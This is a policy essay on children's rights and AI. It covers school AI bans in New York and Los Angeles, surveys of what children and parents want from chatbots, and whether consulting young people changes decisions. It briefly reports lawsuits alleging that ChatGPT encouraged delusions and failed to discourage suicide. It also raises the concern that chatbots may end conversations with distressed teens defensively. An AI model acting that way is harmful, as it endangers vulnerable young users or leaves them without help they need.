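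At a press conference, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, based his case partly on age, contrasting a six-year-old, who is too young to use a stove safely, with a 16-year-old (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). He also said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger students, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit. His distinction by age fits the Convention's idea of evolving capacities fairly well, but the Los Angeles rule fits it badly because it treats a 17-year-old like a first-grader. The district does present the rule as a pause while it reviews its policy.

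In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) traces both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools. She also doubts that districts can enforce them, since companies keep adding AI to software that schools already use.

### Did anyone ask the students?

New York consulted students, but it is hard to tell what difference they made. In March 2026 the city had proposed guidance with a traffic-light system that left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. New York City Public Schools (2026) published praise for the guidance from a parent representative, who said that the district had developed it with "parents and communities" but did not mention students. Thousands of other parents then petitioned for a moratorium, as Gould (2026) describes in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels,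 conceded that the draft had "missed the mark".

*A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, which sets out New York City Public Schools' September policy, says the policy reflects feedback from families, educators and students, including from a public consultation in the spring. It doesn't separate what students wanted from what everyone else wanted. It says families have a voice in future decisions through parent councils, the citywide education panel and each school's leadership team. High school leadership teams include students, but a 12-year-old covered by the moratorium would mostly have to rely on her parents.

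Some students found other ways to speak, such as testifying at school board meetings and City Council hearings. Gould (2026) interviewed some of them, members of two activist groups, for *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*. Juno Hayes, 17, wanted schools to drop AI entirely. Sika Agbkou, 16, thought students were split about evenly between those who liked being spared the work and those who worried about the harm. These students had chosen to campaign on the issue, so their views can't be taken to represent those of the other 900,000 students.

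The moratorium lets teachers use AI to plan lessons, and several students complained that the results still reached them. Yelani Joseph, a high school junior, described slides for a health class on pregnancy whose captions were "genuine gibberish". Agbkou objected that teachers did not have to meet the standard they set for students. A parent might never see those slides, and a teacher who made them has little reason to mention them.

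Students will have a more formal role in the next policy. They will sit on a Technology in Schools Coalition with educators, parents, politicians, unions and experts. The coalition is due to recommend in April 2027 what to do after the first year, but the city can reject its advice.

The Los Angeles school district almost certainly did not consult students before it blocked their use of AI, since even the elected school board appears to have had no say. On 1 September, the local news site LAist published Dale's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (2026), with a full headline about how readers could help decide. The next day, officials told the first meeting of the board's AI committee that the block was already in place. The news surprised both the board and parents, Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Members of the group Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to ask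 for restrictions, had to rewrite their speeches to give thanks instead.

LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) describes mixed responses from students and education experts after the ban. The district could still take these into account, since the committee is working on recommendations for a longer-term policy. A temporary ban is also easier to justify without consultation than a permanent one. But students who were using approved tools for their coursework lost them at the start of the school year, without a chance to say what they used them for.

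### What developers can claim

Only OpenAI can change how ChatGPT replies. A parent, a head teacher or a senator can demand a new rule, but the company has to write the training data and check whether the model follows it. Developers can also see failures that nobody else can. A mother may notice that a chatbot replied coldly when her son mentioned a bereavement, but the company can find out whether it did the same to 10,000 other boys.

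Liability gives developers a further claim to authority. A company that has to pay when its chatbot harms a child can reasonably refuse to let someone else write the rule that caused the harm. This is a good argument for letting the developer reject rules it considers dangerous, but a weaker one for letting it decide what childhood should be like, which is still up to the family.

Developers also have a commercial interest in the children whose good they are supposed to judge. *AI, education, and children's rights* argues that companies use what students click and type to improve products they then sell to more schools, so the students in effect work for them unpaid. The comparison is a little strained, since students get something in return and nobody has them use the product for the company's sake, but they seldom choose the product or agree to the exchange. Brighouse held that adults may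 override a child only if they set their own interests aside. Parents often fail to do this, but they at least have to live with an unhappy child, whereas a company may earn more from a lonely teen than from a contented one.

Market power can also let a developer overrule a school. In November 2026, Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that Google would block schools from its search engine unless they opted in to AI. The Los Angeles district said it was reviewing the announcement. It could switch to another search engine, but that would inconvenience hundreds of thousands of people. Voters can remove the school board responsible for the moratorium, but not Google's managers.

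### The state lawsuits and the burden on families

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

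Courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the states win, developers will have a strong reason to fix failures they might otherwise tolerate. But lawsuits are an imprecise way to improve how chatbots treat teens. A company sued for misleading the public about its product can avoid further claims of that kind by promising less, without improving the product. Developers who fear liability may also make their chatbots give a distressed teen a phone number and end the conversation, because that reply is easier to defend in court, even if a longer conversation would have helped her more.

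Campaigners argue that companies should be responsible for keeping children safe, because they design the product and profit from it. Meetali Jain, executive director of Tech Justice Law, represents families whose children have died. She says in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) that OpenAI should accept independent testing and disclose how it plans to make its safeguards work. She does not think anyone can hold companies to their promises while they regulate themselves.

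OpenAI has written that the responsibility should not fall primarily on parents or young people, but its product doesn't always follow that principle. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, pointed out that the teen version of ChatGPT launched with long-term memory unrestricted unless a parent limited it through the parental controls. Memory lets a chatbot bring up last week's argument with a friend, which can make it more useful but also more like a confidant. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this default, but a teen whose parents never link their account gets the less protective setting, and those parents may be the least likely to notice a problem.

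### What governments can require

Governments have authority over all these adults because a child cannot easily protect herself from any of them. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had let her nine-year-old niece sell religious magazines on the street, and said that parents may not make martyrs of their children. Governments limit schools too. A district has a legal duty to provide the assistive technology in a disabled student's education plan, and New York's moratorium does not apply to it.

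Developers face a growing number of laws. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

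Other proposals would give parents more control. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans, age checks and content restrictions treat very different families alike and cut children off from useful tools. She would let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps could block age-restricted content without collecting identity documents. She also praises the CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from April 2026, for letting parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, and parental controls would cost those companies less than a legal duty to prevent harm. Neither fact disproves her point about how much families differ.

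Laws that require parental controls and laws that bind companies directly differ most in what happens when parents do nothing. If a 14-year-old's mother has never heard of linked accounts and doesn't use the controls, a law requiring the company to offer them does little for her daughter, whereas a law that binds the company directly protects the girl from her first message. But a ban would also apply to a 16-year-old whose parents have talked with him about companion chatbots and are happy for him to use one to practise his Spanish. It would override their judgement and his, while parental controls would leave the decision with the family.

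The two sides overlap. Ambrose also wants policymakers to address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, and campaigners for stricter duties don't usually object to parental controls. A law could require some protections everywhere and leave the rest to families. Legislators would still have to decide which ones to require, and *Brown* suggests that a reminder to take a break would survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on a subject.

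Each approach also carries a risk for the teen. Strong parental controls help a careful mother, but they also help a father who wants to find out whether his son is gay. Strict duties on companies protect the son from his father, but they let company lawyers decide how much a chatbot may tell him about being gay. Legislators have to weigh these risks for the son, even though his father can vote them out and he can't.

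## What do children want from AI systems, and do adults agree?

In surveys and consultations published in 2026, many children and many adults wanted chatbots to help children learn, to be accurate and not to act like a boyfriend or girlfriend. Children and adults disagreed more about whether to keep children off a product, how warm a chatbot should sound and how closely adults should watch. The evidence is most limited for children under 16, because their questions in the largest survey covered social media but not chatbots.

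### Whom Savanta asked

For that survey, the UK government's technology department hired the research company Savanta to ask UK families what they thought about social media and AI. Savanta's report, *Children's Wellbeing Online* (June 2026), covers 9,017 people aged 10 to 21 and 5,010 parents, who answered online between 30 March and 20 May. Savanta set quotas for region, social class, age and ethnicity, and weighted the answers to match the population. It reached everyone under 16 through a parent, and both had to consent. That is normal practice, but it may have left out children whose parents take little interest in what they do online.

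Anyone could also answer the same questions on a government website, and 39,116 parents and 5,112 young people did. These people chose to take part and tended to have stronger opinions. Among the parents, 91% agreed with a minimum age of 16 for social media, compared with 76% in the representative survey. Among the young people, 19% supported a full ban, compared with 29% in the representative survey. The website answers therefore probably overstate the gap between parents and children. The figures below come from the representative survey unless stated otherwise.

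Savanta also surveyed more than 2,200 teachers and youth practitioners and worked with youth organisations on seven events for children aged 10 to 18. Savanta's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), published in July, summarises all of this work for young people.

### The argument over a social media ban

The widest gap was over a ban on social media for under-16s, but young people and parents answered different questions. Parents were asked whether they agreed that platforms should have a minimum age of at least 16, and 76% did. Young people could also choose a middle option, which was to let under-16s use some platforms and not others. Of the young people, 48% chose this option and 29% supported a full ban, so 77% wanted to keep under-16s off at least some platforms.

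Parents also seemed less committed to a ban when they had alternatives. Savanta asked them to rank three approaches, and 44% ranked a minimum age for the riskiest functions first, compared with 31% for time limits and 16% for a blanket ban.

| | Aged 10–12 | Aged 13–15 | Aged 16–21 | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a full social media ban for under-16s | 18% | 17% | 40% | 76% (different question) |
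| Would allow under-16s on some platforms only | 53% | 53% | 44% | No data |
| Think limiting certain features would make children safer | 71% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Support daily or overnight time limits | 82% | 80% | 87% | 89% |
| Support a minimum age for AI chatbots | No data | No data | 83% | 84% |
| Support restricting some chatbot features | No data | No data | 90% | 85% |

Support for a ban was more than twice as high among people too old to be affected by it. Hindsight could explain this, since a 19-year-old knows how social media affected her at 14. Restrictions may also be easier to support when they apply to someone else. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and both may be true of the same person.

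Parents and young people also expected different results from the rules. Young people most often predicted that some children would get around them (48%), then that children would be upset (41%) or feel left out (39%). Parents most often predicted that fewer children would see harmful content (48%), though 39% also expected children to get around the rules.

None of the seven events produced strong support for a ban. But Volunteering Matters, a charity that helped to run them, stresses that participants were not defending the internet as it is. At one event a facilitator asked everyone to stand if a stranger had ever contacted them online, and the whole room stood. Many participants had tried app timers and found them too easy to override, so they wanted limits built into the platforms. They pointed out that a teen loses her social life if only her family sets a limit, but loses much less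 if all her friends go offline at the same hour. This is a good argument for universal time limits, and a fairly good one for the ban they did not strongly support, provided the ban works.

### Near-agreement on chatbots, among people over 16

Young people and adults seem to agree on limits for AI chatbots. Among those aged 16 to 21, 83% said chatbots should have minimum age requirements, as did 84% of parents (the July summary gives 85%). Support for restricting certain features was 90% among young people and 85% among parents. Teachers and youth practitioners gave similar answers, at 85% and 86%.

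This is weaker evidence of what children want than it looks, because Savanta put its chatbot questions only to people aged 16 to 21, many of whom are adults. A minimum age of 13 or 16 would not affect any of them, and a minimum of 18 would affect only the 16- and 17-year-olds. People in this age group were more than twice as likely as 13-to-15-year-olds to support a social media ban, so younger teens might well be less keen on age limits for chatbots too. They might still accept limits on features, where the gap between the age groups was only about ten points.

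The question also didn't specify an age. ChatGPT already has a minimum age of 13, so someone happy with that limit could agree, and so could someone who wanted to raise it to 18. The 83% and the 84% may therefore include people who would disagree strongly about what the minimum age should be.

Savanta's questions about particular features are more informative. Parents and young people both saw chatbots mainly as a way to get quick answers and help with schoolwork. The risky feature both groups picked most often was a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner, chosen by 46% of parents and 52% of young people. OpenAI's ban on romantic role-play with teens therefore has support from both generations.

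Further down the list, their priorities differ. Parents' next two concerns were chatbots that seem to have real thoughts or feelings (36%) and chatbots that offer friendship (34%). Young people were more worried about harmful content (49%) and wrong answers that sound confident (47%) than about either of these. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because parents had to choose their top three, while young people could apparently choose more. The order within each group still suggests that parents worry most about attachment, while young people worry about attachment and being misled.

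The same caution applies to the survey's gap over having someone to talk to. Only 6% of parents listed this among the main benefits of chatbots for children, ranking it last, compared with 22% of young people. That is still a minority, but a parent who doesn't see the benefit may have trouble understanding why a teen would miss it.

Perhaps surprisingly, young people were about as willing as parents to restrict private or unmonitored conversations (46% and 43%) and chatbots without parental controls (49% and 45%). A 14-year-old might answer differently, though, because she would be deciding about her own privacy, while a 20-year-old is deciding about someone else's.

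### What younger teens said at the events

The seven events help fill the gap, since most of the participants were under 16. The largest groups were 60 people aged 16 to 18 in Ipswich, 56 aged 13 to 15 in Belfast, 46 aged 13 to 16 in Edinburgh and 40 aged 13 to 15 in Caerphilly. Brighton, Gloucester and Newcastle had 15 to 18 participants each, some as young as 10.

Local organisations brought in the teenage participants. A school hosted the Caerphilly event, a sixth form supplied participants in Ipswich, and a youth council and a theatre group helped in Brighton. Eight "Youth Collaborators" aged 16 to 21 helped design the events and analyse the results. According to the #iWill Movement, which promotes youth social action, they came from its network of young ambassadors, and several describe themselves as activists. Participants may well have talked more freely to these collaborators than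 to a civil servant. But a teen who belongs to a youth council, or whose discussion leader campaigns on online safety, is probably more interested in policy than most of her classmates.

Participants themselves kept raising AI at the events, and at some it came up more than social media did. They used it for revision, and to ask questions they were too embarrassed to ask in class. Their biggest worry was misinformation, especially *deepfakes*, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. They also worried about companion chatbots, relying on AI for schoolwork, and AI that spreads extremism. In Caerphilly and Newcastle, they brought up data centres' use of water for cooling.

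The children's most consistent practical demand was for a law requiring an unmissable label on any image, video or text that AI had created or edited. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, found no mention of labelling in the government's response.

Labels on AI-generated content would spare children some of the work of spotting fakes. Without a label, a 13-year-old who sees a video of a politician, or of a girl in her class, has to judge from the picture whether it is real, and that gets harder as fakes improve. The company whose system generated the video already knows it is AI-generated, and can print a visible mark on the image, attach a record of the file's origin, or hide a pattern in the content that software can detect.

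None of these methods is reliable alone. A user can crop out a visible mark, and a screenshot usually loses the attached record. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off. If most honest content carried a label, a fake without one might look more trustworthy than it does now. The phrase "or edited" is also a problem. Phones routinely use AI to sharpen photographs, and people would soon learn to ignore labels if every holiday picture had one. The children's wording would need work, as it would if adults had proposed it, but they had identified a real problem and the sensible principle that whoever makes the content should disclose how.

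Labelling also has little bearing on how a chatbot should talk, because a teen who opens ChatGPT already knows that AI wrote the reply. The nearest equivalent in a conversation is a rule that the model must be open about being a machine, which OpenAI's rules for teens already encourage.

One group in Newcastle suggested a government-backed health chatbot that would use only sources approved by the National Health Service. They reasoned that young people already ask AI about their health, so improving the answers might be more realistic than stopping them from asking. Participants in Caerphilly wanted to keep accessibility features for disabled users and translation features for people who speak other languages. A broad restriction could easily remove these features by accident.

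### Children's demands in other countries

Outside the UK, the most relevant evidence about under-18s is 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI*, a consultation for the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance. A coalition that included the UN human rights office surveyed 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. Thirteen young people from the advisory boards of two of the coalition's organisations helped shape the questions, interpret the answers and write the recommendations. The survey averaged 23 children per country, far too few to represent any of them, and the coalition did not describe a random sample. The results are best read as the views of the children whom interested organisations managed to reach.

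As in Britain, their main worry was fake information (68%), followed by losing critical thinking skills (42%) and AI using their private information (35%). They also chose "red lines" that AI should never cross. The most common was fake images or videos of people (60%), followed by designs that manipulate children or make them addicted (53%) and the collection of private information (53%). Fewer (40%) chose the use of AI without telling children about it.

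The children held companies most responsible for keeping AI safe (50%), then parents and families (41%) and governments (37%). Children themselves came last (22%). Participants at the British events also wanted binding rules that make companies fix their products, because they didn't expect companies to give up profitable features voluntarily. OpenAI has accepted most of the responsibility too, so all three agree in general terms that the main duty lies with companies.

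The recommendations go further than the survey in one place, where they state that children are clear that AI should never replace family, friends, teachers, doctors or therapists. Most of the children said this about family time (69%), teachers (66%) and friendships (61%), but only 41% said it about doctors and therapists, the lowest figure on the list. The body of the document notes "a bit more openness" on health advice and mental health support, and 14% of the children already used AI to talk about their feelings. The thirteen advisers may have thought harder about the risks than the children surveyed. Still, a developer who read only the recommendations would wrongly think that most of the children had said AI should never replace therapists. *AI amplifies 'misinformation around dieting, mental health and politics', young people say* (Murray, 2026) reports that young people in Ireland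 also told researchers a chatbot should not act as someone's therapist.

An earlier British effort, the Children's Manifesto for the Future of AI, came out of a summit that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, helped to organise in February 2025. About 150 children aged 8 to 18 took part. They asked world leaders to involve children in decisions about AI, make the technology safe and fair, and reduce its environmental impact. A manifesto like this shows what children raise when they can set the agenda, but not how many others agree or what they would give up to get what they ask for.

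Youth campaigners have more political goals than the children surveyed. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists one American group's top goals: preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own AI laws, protecting people against digital fakes, and design that helps and protects people. The last two resemble what children said in the surveys. The first two hardly appear there, and few 12-year-olds have a view on whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. Campaigners' goals are therefore poor evidence of what children in general want, though they still deserve attention because campaigners often notice problems before the public does.

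Young people on advisory councils tend to ask for better products and more influence. In ConnectSafely's *Youth Open Letter on Online Safety Policy*, teen councils from several organisations asked policymakers and companies to include them in decisions, improve design, teach digital literacy and enforce privacy protections, rather than rely on restrictions alone. Some adult campaigners want much tighter restrictions. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reports that a coalition from across the political spectrum, including the author Jonathan Haidt's group, argued that minors should not use humanlike AI companions at all.

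### What teens look for in a chatbot character

General opinions about risk are least likely to match teens' behavior with AI companions. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teens had used an AI companion. A third of those users had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person, and a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

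In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied what young people wanted from Character.AI before it closed open-ended chats to under-18s. They analysed posts by 4,172 users of the company's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. Half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17, about 62% were female or non-binary, and 59% had created their own characters.

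Blake and her co-authors found that users turned to the characters for three reasons: to calm down or feel better ("restoration"), to experiment with stories ("exploration"), and to try out who they might be ("transformation"). The characters fell into seven types, including a "Soother", a "Trickster" and a "Dark Soul". A girl who writes a tragic vampire and then argues with him for an hour is doing something different from a girl who asks a chatbot to love her, but a filter might not distinguish between them.

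Blake and colleagues illustrate that difficulty with Anthropic's research on how people use Claude, in which the company's classifiers often mislabelled *Dungeons & Dragons* role-play as harmful. They argue that adults risk designing safety measures for imagined young users instead of real ones. However, their evidence comes from enthusiasts on Character.AI's Discord server, so it probably leaves out people who tried the app, found it creepy and left.

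A chatbot that declines to help and stops there may also serve teens badly, as An and colleagues argued. *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People* (2024) provides some support for this. Jordyn Young and colleagues asked 622 young people to compare human and AI replies to messages from people seeking help, without telling them which were which. Participants preferred the AI replies to messages about relationships, self-expression and physical health, but preferred the human replies to messages about suicidal thoughts.

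One plausible reason is that chatbots at the time usually answered any mention of suicide with an apology and advice to see a professional. Current models often say more. But the participants were judging replies to someone else, and a reply they liked may not make the recipient safer. The study supports listening to young people about how a referral sounds, but clinicians would have to establish whether the referral works.

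### When parents and children read the same reply

In *"I am here for you"* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang showed the same chatbot conversations to 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. This avoided a problem with surveys that ask about "chatbots", which can't show whether parents and children have the same chatbot in mind. Each pair read two versions of a chatbot's response to an everyday social problem. In the *relational* version, the chatbot spoke warmly in the first person and promised support. In the *transparent* version, it said explicitly that it wasn't human and kept to an informative tone.

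The children preferred the relational chatbot more often than the transparent one. Parents were more likely than the children to prefer the transparent one. The children found the relational chatbot, which was warmer, more likeable, more trustworthy and more like a person, but they rated the two about equally helpful.

OpenAI's August 2026 rules are closer to the parents' preference. They would rule out some of the relational style but still allow a kind tone.

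Children who preferred the relational chatbot also reported more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends, than the others. A supporter of warm chatbots could say that these children need the comfort most, while a critic could say that they are the most likely to become dependent on the chatbot. The experiment can't settle this, because the children read a single short exchange and nobody followed what happened to them afterwards.

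Adults also disagree with one another. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yaman Yu and colleagues showed parents and experts in developmental psychology excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions, and held 26 interviews. Parents tended to treat a single event, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, as high risk. The experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Parents wanted broader oversight of the conversations, while the experts would generally alert an adult only in a crisis.

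A father who reads one line about suicide in his daughter's chat cannot know whether she is in danger or quoting a song, and he would rather get many false alarms than miss a real emergency. A psychologist has seen false alarms make teens less willing to talk. The study is small and did not ask young people to judge the excerpts, so it doesn't show which approach they would trust.

### Disagreements about means and about values

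One way to sort these disputes is by whether they would remain if everyone agreed on the facts. Nobody in these studies defended deepfakes of classmates, chatbots that give harmful advice, or products that make children compulsive users. Parents and children agree that these harms should be prevented, and disagree mostly about how.

The dispute over the social media ban is partly factual. Young people's first objection was that a ban wouldn't work, because it is easy to lie about one's age or borrow a parent's login. Evidence could disprove this prediction. Some participants at the events said they would upload a passport to prove their age if the checks worked. Others feared that hackers would get the data, which is also partly a factual question. Among 16-to-21-year-olds in the representative survey, 66% thought age checks would help keep them safer.

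Their second objection was that a ban would be unfair, because it would take away a place where they had grown up and offer nothing in return. A perfectly enforced ban would make this complaint stronger. A mother may think that losing group chats for two years is a small loss compared with serious harm, and her son may think it is a large one, even if they agree on how likely the harm is. They disagree about values, or at least about how much each thing matters.

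People disagree about both facts and values when they debate whether a chatbot should say "I'm here for you." If long-term studies found that such phrases don't make teens more dependent, some parents would probably stop objecting. Others would still think a machine shouldn't say this to a child, because the child will take it to mean something that isn't true. But a teen can know it isn't true and still find it comforting, as people do with characters in novels.

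Privacy may divide families more deeply, but there is little direct evidence of what children under 16 think about privacy when they use chatbots. Savanta asked whether to restrict unmonitored chats, but did not ask anyone under 16. *Me & AI* asked about companies collecting private information, not about parents reading conversations. The adolescents whom the UN committee consulted did ask for confidential health services online. Better detection would send parents fewer false alarms, which would reduce some of the conflict. But it would not help a boy who wants to talk to a chatbot about his sexuality without his parents knowing, if his parents believe they ought to know.

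### Which children want what

Averages also hide differences among children. In Savanta's survey, girls and young women were more wary of technology than boys and young men. They were more likely to say social media made them anxious (45% against 34%), and those aged 16 to 21 were more likely to select almost every chatbot risk listed. Male respondents were more likely to reject any age restriction on social media. Yet girls and non-binary people made up most of the keen Character.AI users that Blake and colleagues studied. The wary girls and the keen users may be different people, or the same girls may enjoy the characters and also see the danger.

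Disabled young people reported more harm from social media, with 48% saying it made them anxious, compared with 34% of those without a disability. But 79% also said it helped them feel connected. At the events, young people from rural areas or from minority faiths and cultures described it as their main way to meet others like themselves. Restricting social media may cut some teenagers off from most of their friends, while others would lose only some entertainment.

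The children with the most at stake may be the hardest to consult. A project published by the Nuffield Foundation tried to reach them by training young people from Dundee as researchers, who worked with youth workers in four parts of Britain. The participants included young people who had experienced poverty, homelessness, social care or exclusion from school. An advisory council that recruits through schools and youth clubs would probably reach fewer such young people.

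In Kim, Xie and Yang's study, the children who liked the warm chatbot tended to be the more anxious ones. If a panel of confident sixth-formers told a developer to make its chatbot cooler and more factual, they could be right about the risk of a warm tone, but the change would matter more to a lonely 12-year-old than to any of them.

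## Does consulting children change what is decided?

Consulting children can change what adults decide, but good evidence that it has done so is rare. Researchers have found clearer evidence that consultation benefits the children who take part than that it affects decisions. In 2026 the British government asked thousands of young people about social media and AI, and published enough detail for outsiders to compare what the young people asked for with what the government decided. The government acted on several concerns that young people shared with adults, overruled most young people on a social media ban, and never replied to their request for labels on AI-generated content.

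### What counts as tokenism

The psychologist Roger Hart gave the best-known account of tokenism in *Children's Participation*, a 1992 essay for UNICEF. He borrowed the idea of a ladder from Sherry Arnstein, who had used one in 1969 to rank how much power American officials gave to citizens. Hart's ladder has eight rungs. He did not count the lowest three, which are manipulation, decoration and tokenism, as participation. The other five, in ascending order, are assigned but informed; consulted and informed; adult-initiated decisions shared with children; child-initiated and child-directed projects; and child-initiated decisions shared with adults.

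Hart's example of tokenism was a conference panel for which adults pick a few charming, articulate children but give them no time to prepare or to consult the children they are supposed to represent. He cited Nickelodeon, the children's television company, as an example of genuine consultation. It made cheap versions of new programmes, let a panel of children criticise them, and then showed the same panel the reworked versions. A chatbot developer could do much the same with draft replies.

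Hart called the conference panel tokenism because the children had little control over the subject and little chance to form a view of it. People now use the word more often for consultation that has little chance of affecting the decision. These are different faults, since children can choose the topic, prepare for weeks, and speak freely without changing what is decided.

In *Pathways to Participation* (2001), Harry Shier proposed an alternative to Hart's ladder. He dropped its three lowest rungs and described five levels, at which adults listen to children, help them express their views, take those views into account, involve them in making decisions, and finally share power and responsibility with them. At each level, Shier asked whether staff are willing to act (an *opening*), whether they have the means (an *opportunity*), and whether their organisation's policy requires it (an *obligation*).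 He thought an organisation had to take children's views into account to satisfy Article 12.

Shier's questions apply well to companies. An employee on OpenAI's policy team who wanted to hear from teens would be an opening, and a budget and a recruited panel would make it an opportunity. It would become an obligation if the group that approves changes to the Under-18 Principles had to answer the panel's comments before approving any change. Without that obligation, the arrangement might end when the employee changed jobs.

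Critics object to ranking participation at all. Phil Treseder, who wrote training materials on involving young people, rearranged the upper rungs of Hart's ladder in a circle in 1997 so that none would look better than the others. Hart complained in 2008 that people were using the ladder as a complete measuring tool, which he had never intended. A higher rung isn't always better for the child. A girl recovering from an eating disorder may be glad to comment on how a chatbot talks about food but not want responsibility for a rule that other ill girls will depend on.

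A project's rung on the ladder of participation describes how adults ran the process, which may have little to do with its effect. A single survey that persuades a company to remove a harmful feature does more for children than a permanent panel whose advice nobody follows.

### What the reviews found

In *Measuring the Magic?* (2002), Perpetua Kirby and Sara Bryson reviewed research on young people's participation in public decisions. They found that young people gained confidence and skills from good projects. But they concluded that young people still had little impact on public decisions, and that few organisations had tried to find out how much. In *Is Anyone Listening?* (2015), Anne Crowley similarly described a great deal of participation but little evidence that it had influenced policy.

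Researchers have studied schools more systematically. A 2012 review by Ursula Mager and Peter Nowak covered 32 publications on what happens when students take part in school decisions. They found moderate evidence of effects on students' life skills, democratic skills and relationships with adults, and on the ethos of the school, but none of these is a change in what the school decided.

The influence of consulting children is hard to establish, partly because it is hard to measure. Researchers often ask the young people and the staff whether participation made a difference, and both have reasons to say yes. Comparing a draft with the final version is better, but only works if somebody kept the draft. Even then, a charity or a committee of parents may have asked for the same change. An official may also drop a bad idea after talking to a 15-year-old without recording why, so a lack of evidence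 doesn't prove that children had no influence.

Influence is easier to see when young people make the decision themselves. In 2014 Boston let residents aged 12 to 25 vote on how to spend $1 million of the city's capital budget, and the winning projects included laptops for high schools. San Francisco gives its Youth Commission less power. The city's supervisors must normally send it any proposal that primarily affects young people and wait for its comments before they act, but they can still ignore its advice.

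### Who gets a seat on a youth council

Youth councils tend to attract young people who are already confident and doing well at school. Michael Wyness's *Children Representing Children* (2009) describes British youth councils that struggled to represent disadvantaged young people. Alan Turkie, who had worked with the UK Youth Parliament, made a similar criticism of youth parliaments in 2010. Elections don't necessarily help, because a teen excluded from school is unlikely to stand in one.

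Good debaters are more likely to persuade an official, so a council full of them may have more influence than one chosen by lot, but the changes it wins may matter mostly to good debaters. Organisers can recruit a wider range of children through hostels, youth workers and special schools, and pay for the preparation that other members get at home. This takes time and money that a company preparing to launch a product may not want to spend.

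Open surveys have the same problem. The *Summary of evidence document* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges that parents and children from poorer backgrounds were underrepresented in responses to the public consultation on children's lives online. The department had commissioned a representative survey partly for this reason.

### How 116,211 responses became 14,000 children

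That consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026. DSIT published a count of responses on 4 June, a progress statement on 15 June and its full response in July, all under the same title.

Ministers said that more than 116,000 people had responded. The exact total, 116,211, is the number of responses, and some people may have sent more than one. It also includes 33,141 campaign emails with identical or nearly identical wording, so considerably fewer people wrote their own answers.

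The figure of 14,000 children combines 5,113 answers to an open online survey with 9,017 from the representative one. Both surveys accepted people up to the age of 21, so an unknown share of these "children" were adults. Savanta, which ran both surveys, did not combine their results, so its report describes about 9,000 young people rather than 14,000. The figure of 54,000 parents includes 44,127 from the two parents' surveys, and the rest seem to be the roughly 10,000 parents who filled in the full public questionnaire.

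Ministers mostly quoted the open surveys, including the finding that nine in ten parents backed a ban. But DSIT had warned that only the representative surveys could support conclusions about the whole country.

Two official documents put the same young people on opposite sides of the debate over restricting social media for under-16s. In the open survey, 19% supported a minimum age of 16 for all social media, 47% wanted under-16s to have access to some platforms, and 34% opposed age restrictions. In July, DSIT cited the 47% as evidence that many young people did not favour restrictions. The culture department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026) instead reports that two-thirds of young people thought under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms, which requires adding the 47% to the 19%. Both are fair descriptions of the answers.

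### What young people asked for and what they got

| Subject | What young people said | What the government decided by July 2026 | How it treated the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media ban for under-16s | Most preferred access to some platforms, or no age restriction | A ban on major platforms, planned for spring 2027 | Considered and rejected, with reasons |
| Chatbots that mimic friendship | 68% of those aged 16 to 21 in the open survey saw particular risks | No ban on friendly chatbots; no sexual role-play for under-18s | Accepted the concern in part |
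| Mandatory breaks | 59% of those aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations | Regular breaks for all under-18s, with the length and frequency still to be settled | Accepted the concern; chose its own remedy |
| AI literacy | Participants at the youth events wanted it in the school curriculum | New lessons from September 2026 and a new curriculum taught from September 2028 | Accepted, but much of it was already planned |
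| Labels on AI-generated content | The most consistent practical demand at the youth events | No measure | No reply |

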